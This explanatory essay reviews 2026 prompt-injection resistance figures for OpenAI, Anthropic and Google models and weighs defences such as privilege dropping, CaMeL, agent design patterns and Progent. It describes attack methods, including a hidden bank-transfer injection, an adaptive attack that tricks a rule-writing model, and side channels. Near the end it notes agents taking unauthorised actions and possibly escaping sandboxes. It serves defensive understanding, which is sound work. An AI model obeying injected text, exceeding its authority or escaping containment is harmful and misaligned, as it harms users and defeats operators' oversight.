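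*OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, while indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time. GPT-6 Sol, released in October, resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026), which takes the second figure from a blog's reading of the system card. If the tests are comparable, the success rate of indirect attacks fell by about a quarter between the two models, to 2.87%, but it remains far above the rate for direct attacks.

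Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has reported larger gains. According to VentureBeat, the share of attacks that hijacked its models when they operated a web browser without extra safeguards fell from 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, and 5.9% for Mythos Preview, which was not then on sale. With safeguards on, the rate for Opus 4.8 was 0.5%. For its successor, Opus 5, it was zero across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it included.

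There is less evidence on Google's newest models. The security vendor PromptArmor advertises its *FrontierBreach* as the only known benchmark on which any attack has succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon. The claim promotes PromptArmor's product, but it also implies that no attack succeeded against the model on any other benchmark the company knew of.

A model from 2026 is much harder to hijack than one from 2024, which David C's premise gave no reason to expect. But a low success rate for attacks in one setting is weak evidence of a low rate in another. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but that 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when it operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning. By the 200th attempt in that setting, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with safeguards. The drop from 31.5% to 0.5% for Opus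 4.8 also came from safeguards added to the model, so it is not evidence that the model itself had learned to separate instructions from data.

Tests can also miss attacks that a determined person finds. A commissioned test of Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code recorded an attack success rate of 0.00% in 72 scenarios, each run ten times. Heaton (2026) reports in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* that the researcher Johann Rehberger then succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of targeted attempts.

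Opus 5.5 resists instructions in web pages and tool results better than its predecessor, but *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (Digital Matters, 2026) reports that it does worse with text that users paste into the conversation. This is probably because pasted text arrives in the user's own message, so a model that ranks text by source gives it the user's authority. Programmers make the same mistake when they join a visitor's input to an SQL command, but they can correct their code, while an office worker who pastes in a supplier's email has no separate field to put it in.

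In December 2025, the month of David C's post, OpenAI said that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully "solved". The Decoder contrasts this statement with the results for Opus 5, but the two are compatible, because a falling attack success rate does not guarantee that every attack will fail.

### What repeated attempts show

Most of these figures give the chance that a single attempt succeeds, but an attacker can usually try again. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for that model, released in November 2025, after one, ten and a hundred attempts on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.047)^*n*. The last column shows what the chance would be if no attempt could succeed in 37% of the scenarios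 and each attempt in the rest had a 7.5% chance of success.

| Attempts | Reported | Independent attempts at 4.7% | 37% of scenarios never fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.0% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

If the attempts were independent, each with the average 4.7% chance of success, almost all the cases would have been broken within a hundred attempts, but more than a third held. This is probably because the scenarios differ. Some can be broken in a few attempts while others withstand many, so the average describes neither group. The last column fits the results well, but its two parameters were chosen to match the first and last rows, so only the middle row tests it. "Never" here means only "not within a hundred attempts on this benchmark".

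The gap is therefore reassuring only for applications that resemble the resistant scenarios. In the weaker group, an attacker who can try a hundred times is almost certain to succeed. A developer may not know which group an application belongs to.

Newer models show the same pattern at much lower rates. TechFeed reports that attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, compared with about 3% if the attempts were independent. For Opus 4.8, the rates were 0.5% and 5.5%, compared with about 7%. These figures can't be compared directly with those for Opus 4.5, because they come from a new benchmark of 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that replaced one Claude models had nearly saturated. A fixed set of attacks is also closer to the static tests that Nasr and colleagues criticised than to an attacker who adapts. Small rates still matter when attackers can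 easily make many attempts. If someone sent an injection to a million assistants and 0.2% followed it, 2,000 attacks would succeed.

An attacker has zero chance of turning a value into a command in a correctly parameterised query, however many times they try, because the database fixes the command before the attacker's text arrives. The zero for Opus 5 in the browser is only the observed result in 129 scenarios. Even if those were a random sample of all the situations the model will meet, that result would be unsurprising with a true failure rate as high as about 2%. Attackers also look for scenarios that nobody tested rather than sampling at random.

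## The post's advice: limit what the system can do

No model offers the guarantee that a parameterised query does, so David C assumes that some injections will succeed. He advises four steps: make developers and organisations aware of the problem, design the system securely, make attacks harder, and monitor what happens. Of these, only secure design firmly limits what a successful attack can do. He aligns the steps with the European standard ETSI TS 104 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems.

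### Awareness, and whether to use an LLM at all

David C writes that even experienced web developers often don't understand prompt injection well, and that some courses on building AI systems leave it out. Security teams and the managers responsible for a system's risks also need to know that no product will remove the risk of prompt injection, so they will have to manage it for as long as the system runs.

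David C says that if a system cannot tolerate the residual risk, it may not be a good use for an LLM. He sets no threshold, but his advice to assume that an attacker can use all of an agent's tools suggests a way to judge the risk. An organisation can list the tools and ask whether it could accept a stranger using them. It could easily accept this for an assistant that searches a public product catalogue, but not for one that can pay any supplier any amount, even if injections rarely succeed. Removing or restricting a tool may make the risk acceptable.

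### Dropping to the privileges of whoever wrote the text

David C wants developers to rely on deterministic safeguards, which are rules that ordinary code enforces outside the model, whatever the model outputs. The simplest one, which he takes from a discussion on X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that while processing text from some party, an LLM should have only that party's privileges. A company wouldn't give outsiders access to its privileged tools, so it shouldn't give that access to an LLM reading their emails.

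The idea is much older than LLMs. Narisetty and colleagues describe a security model that K. J. Biba published in 1977, in which a program that reads less trusted data drops to that data's trust level and can no longer change anything above it.

David C's 2023 post contains a good case for trying the rule out. A bank gives its customers an assistant that answers questions about their money and carries out instructions. An attacker sends a customer a transaction request with an injection hidden in the reference. When the customer asks "am I spending more this month?", the assistant reads the reference and sends the customer's money to the attacker. With the rule in force, the same attack would go like this:

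1. The customer asks the question. So far the assistant has read only the customer's words and the bank's own, so it has the customer's privileges and could make a transfer.
2. The assistant requests the recent transactions. The bank's code knows that outsiders wrote some of the references, so it lowers the assistant's privileges before passing them on. An outsider can send the customer a request but cannot take money from the account.
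3. The model reads the injection and, in the worst case, follows it and asks for a transfer.
4. The bank's code refuses, because the assistant no longer has that privilege. It makes no difference how persuasive the injection was.
5. The assistant answers the customer's question.

Taken literally, the rule would also stop the assistant from answering the customer, since an outsider has no right to see the customer's transactions. A workable version lets the assistant keep what it has read and reply to the customer, but blocks every other way for money or information to leave. An injection could still corrupt the reply, for example by making the assistant report that spending has fallen when it has risen.

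The bank also loses a useful function. A customer can no longer say "pay Anna what she asked me for", because the assistant has to read Anna's request first, and reading it removes the assistant's power to pay. A separate confirmation could restore this function. The assistant would only propose the payment, and the bank's app would show the recipient and the amount on a screen the model does not control. The app must take these details from the payment order itself, because the model's description could be false. If the customer approves, the payment goes ahead on the customer's authority.

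Confirmations work less well the more often people see them. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) warn in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that tired or overloaded users approve unsafe actions. It is better to avoid needing confirmations where possible. The model needs only dates and amounts to find out whether spending has risen, and the bank's code could supply those without the references. An attacker can't write an instruction in a field that accepts only a number. The assistant could then keep its privileges, though it couldn't say what the money was for.

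### CaMeL

The rule takes privileges away as soon as untrusted text arrives. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, lets an agent keep more of its privileges by using separate models to plan and to read untrusted text. It builds on a proposal Willison made in 2023, in which an LLM without tools reads the untrusted text and a second LLM, which never sees that text, can use tools.

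Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who include Debenedetti, illustrate the approach with a user who wants today's schedule sent to their boss, John Doe. The planning model sees only this request and turns it into a short program:

1. Read today's calendar and store the result as *x*.
2. Have the model without tools tidy up *x*.
3. Email *x* to John Doe's address.

Ordinary software then runs the program. An injection planted in a calendar entry cannot add a step, because the planning model finished the program before anything read the calendar. This is close to a parameterised query, with *x* as the placeholder.

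A fixed list of steps gives less protection when untrusted data determines where something is sent. Suppose the user asks to send the schedule to whoever is running tomorrow's meeting. The address must come from the calendar, and an attacker who wrote the entry could supply their own. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its origin and who may read it, and applies those labels to anything the program computes from that value. Before an action with consequences, ordinary code checks the labels against a policy. The policy might allow an email to an address the user gave, but require the user's approval for an address taken from the calendar.

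Narisetty and colleagues report CaMeL's results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in settings such as banking and office work, with injections planted in the data. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and none of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. This trade-off seems worthwhile for an agent that moves money, but the lost tasks and extra tokens may be too much for one that only sorts newsletters.

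This zero is better evidence than a zero from testing a model alone. If the labels, the policy and the code are correct, it follows from how the system works, whether or not the model resists the attacker's text.

### How much flexibility to give up

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer reliable safety while they depend on current models. They ask instead which restricted agents can still do useful work. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger an action that harms the system or its surroundings. They describe six designs, which leave an attacker different amounts of influence:

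| Design | Restriction | What an injection can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads any data | What goes into those calls, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about that document |
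| Dual LLM | The model that plans never sees untrusted text, and the model that reads it has no tools | The content that the reading model returns |
| Code then execute (CaMeL's approach) | The model writes a program before any software touches the data | The content that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | The action chosen before the deletion |

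An action selector would suit a customer service chatbot that directs people to the right settings page. It couldn't tell a customer what was in their last order, because it never reads the order. For the chatbot to answer that question, the developer has to let the model read more, which also gives an attacker more opportunities.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend map-reduce or a dual LLM for screening CVs. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each CV, so one candidate's hidden text cannot lower another's score. That text can still raise the candidate's own score, which is what the candidate in David C's example wanted.

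### What remains exposed

Controls on actions don't stop injections whose only effect is misleading text, such as the manipulated CV score. CaMeL's designers explicitly exclude these attacks from its goals. Narisetty and colleagues expect the problem to grow as people act on more text written by agents.

Labels can also be wrong from the start. Systems of this kind normally trust the user's whole message, including any text pasted from elsewhere. FIDES, another system that labels data, treats text as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. The code may then apply its policy correctly to wrongly labelled data.

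Even when data is labelled correctly, a program can reveal information through its behaviour, which is called a side channel. If a program fetches a certain web page only when a private figure is above £1,000, the page's owner can infer from a visit that the figure is above that amount, even though the program never sends it. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two working side channels against their own system, including one in which the attacker causes an error that leaks information.

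Narisetty and colleagues think the deepest difficulty is that many ordinary tasks require untrusted text to cause an action. For example, a user might ask an agent to read an email and add any meeting it proposes to the calendar. Blocking the action makes the agent useless for the task. Asking the user to approve it brings back the problem of approval fatigue, and an attacker can also try to deceive the user.

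### Progent under an adaptive attack

Developers had tested these outside defences mainly on fixed collections of attacks, which is also how they had tested the defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues ran a more demanding test on Progent, a system that checks each tool call against a list of rules. A rule can allow a tool, forbid it, or allow it only under certain conditions. Developers can add Progent to an existing agent without rebuilding the agent, a practical advantage over CaMeL.

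Progent's rules are deterministic, but a model may write them. *Progent* (2025) describes a version in which an LLM drafts rules to suit the user's request, then checks after a tool call whether the result calls for changing them. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that an injection in a tool's results may therefore lead the system to loosen its own restrictions.

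Narisetty and colleagues aimed their adaptive attack at this weakness. They disguised the malicious action as a harmless step that someone had already authorised, hoping that the model writing the rules would permit it. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with freely available weights, and did tasks from three parts of AgentDojo. The table gives the averages of three runs:

| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
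|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, Slack (workplace chat) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, office workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **Mean attack success** | **25.8%** | **4.2%** | **2.6%** |
| Mean share of user tasks completed | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent cut the mean attack success rate to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack did not raise that mean. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the gentler wording meant to fool the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey. In that case, the low figure partly reflects a weak attack. In banking, the adaptive attack raised the success rate by 1.8 percentage points. They dismiss that increase as within one standard deviation, but it is larger than either of the deviations they report (0.7 and 1.3).

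With Progent, the agent completed far fewer tasks and needed about 15 times as many LLM calls for each one. In the office workspace, no attack succeeded even without a defence, so Progent brought no measurable gain in security there, but it cut the share of completed tasks from 56.3% to 28.5%.

This was a small test, with eight user tasks from each part of the benchmark and one handwritten style of attack. Narisetty and colleagues didn't try automated attacks like those that defeated most of the defences inside models. They also didn't try an attack that uses only permitted actions, which could be a serious gap because Progent checks which tool an agent calls and with what arguments, but not where the arguments came from. If the rules let an agent email a colleague, for example, an attacker might still choose what the email says.

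### Making attacks harder and noticing them

David C's third step covers marking untrusted text and similar techniques, which make injection less likely to succeed but don't limit the damage if it does. He tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and to prefer suppliers who understand how their product reduces the risk.

For monitoring, he recommends working out what normal behaviour looks like and logging enough to spot departures from it. The log might include the model's full input and output and its tool calls. Failed tool calls deserve particular attention because an attacker will probably need several attempts to get an injection right. An early attempt may make the model request a tool it doesn't have or an action the rules forbid. In the bank example, a refused transfer would be highly suspicious if the customer had only asked about spending. The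 bank could then investigate before the attacker found a version that worked.

Failed calls give this warning only if the system's permissions are narrow. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with the NCSC and four other agencies, describes a purchasing agent with broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent, then uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The agent is allowed to do all of this, so no call has to fail, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent did it. An attacker could also practise on a copy of the system, where the victim would never see the failed calls.

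### Official advice in 2026

The joint guidance, published in May 2026, is stricter than David C's post. He would accept any use whose residual risk the organisation can tolerate, while ASD and its partners tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them unrestricted access. The bank assistant handles sensitive data, so it would probably fail that test even with the privilege rule in place. The agencies also warn against checking permissions only when a system starts, since an attacker can exploit an outdated approval. The Willison–Bista rule needs fresh checks too, because an agent's privileges change with what it reads.

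The NCSC's guidance on agents had a more encouraging tone. It advised organisations to start small and plan for failure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

On 20 August the NCSC added interim advice, *Managing the cyber risk of agentic AI*, after several incidents in which AI models took actions nobody had authorised. Mascellino (2026) reports in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* that the NCSC told organisations not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model or agent framework. For higher-risk uses, it recommended running agents in a sandbox (an environment sealed off from other systems), blocking network connections by default where possible, and issuing short-lived credentials that cover only the task. It also said organisations should be able to halt an agent immediately.

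These controls limit the damage whether an outsider has hijacked the agent or the agent has gone wrong on its own. But the NCSC also warned that an agent might find flaws in the controls and escape its sandbox. That qualifies David C's advice, because a deterministic safeguard works regardless of what the model outputs only if its code has no flaw that the output could exploit.

Australia's position appeared to harden in September, when iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed* reported that the agency was urging "harness controls". A harness is the software that connects a model to tools and carries out its requests, so this is the same remedy David C proposed. The headline is firmer than his "good chance" that no full fix will come, though headlines had also made his wording sound firmer. In October the NCSC introduced a chapter on AI in its research problem book, saying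 that the newest systems were changing what attackers and defenders could do.
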